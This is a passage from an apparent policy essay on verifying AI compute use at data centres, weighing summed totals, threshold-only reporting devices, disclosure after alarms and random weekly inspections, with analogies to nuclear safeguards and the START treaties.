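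The sum gives a large customer much less protection. If one developer used 25,000 of those 100,000 chips and the rest belonged to 75 small customers, the end of the developer's run would lower the total by a quarter, about 14 times the normal variation in the others' combined use. Thresholds target developers of this size. Summing therefore can't keep a frontier run secret, but it is still worthwhile because it protects customers whom the rules don't concern.

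A total can also reveal one customer's work. If only two customers share a site, each can subtract its own work from the total to find the other's. An observer who receives both the total for all chips and the total for all chips except one customer's can subtract to find that customer's work. The party that adds up the numbers also sees each one, unless the chips disguise them, for example by adding random numbers that cancel in the sum. If a chip failed before reporting, the remaining random numbers would not cancel, so the system would need a way to correct the total.

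#### Answering only yes or no

A trusted device at the data centre could keep the bins private and report only whether the work in a given period exceeded a threshold. One answer reveals very little, but a verifier who could choose a new threshold for each question would halve the possible range every time. The example fleet can do at most 1.94×10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so ten answers would determine its total for that period to within 1.9×10^23 FLOP. The parties would therefore have to fix the thresholds and periods in advance.

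Even a fixed question can reveal timing if the device answers it every day. When the answer for the example run changes from no to yes, an observer learns that the fleet has just passed 10^26 FLOP. Asking once a quarter would reveal less but might delay the alarm.

A fleet that only serves customers will eventually pass the threshold too, so the device would be more useful if it reported whether the unexplained work had passed a limit. It would then need the list of declared jobs, and both sides would have to trust its program as well as its hardware. The verifier could not detect a mistake in the calculation from a yes-or-no answer.

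#### Opening the details on suspicion

The operator could keep the hourly bins and give the verifier only totals, along with hashes that would reveal any later change to the bins. If the totals raised an alarm, the operator would have to disclose the bins for the weeks in question. In nuclear accounting, Avenhaus similarly treats an alarm as the first of several stages, with further checks before anyone concludes that a theft took place. In 1985, Avenhaus and colleagues noted that inspectors had no generally accepted procedure for those checks. An agreement on chips should settle the procedure before the first alarm.

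False alarms would expose some innocent customers. If a verifier monitored 20 fleets and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm every year, an average of one honest operator a year would have to open its records. The verifier could reduce this by raising the alarm threshold, but would then miss more hidden runs. A slow diversion might also never raise enough suspicion to make an operator open its records.

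Random checks would help with that. Suppose an operator hides work in 13 weeks of a year, and the verifier opens four weeks that the operator couldn't predict. The chance that at least one of them contains hidden work is

1 − (39 × 38 × 37 × 36) / (52 × 51 × 50 × 49) ≈ 70%.

The other 48 weeks stay closed. After finding the right week, the verifier must still recognise that the work in it doesn't match the declared jobs. Shavit's inspections of randomly chosen chips rely on the same principle, and they have a precedent in arms control. Under the START treaties, Russia let American inspectors make random checks of its missiles, and in return could be sure that the United States was keeping to the same limits.
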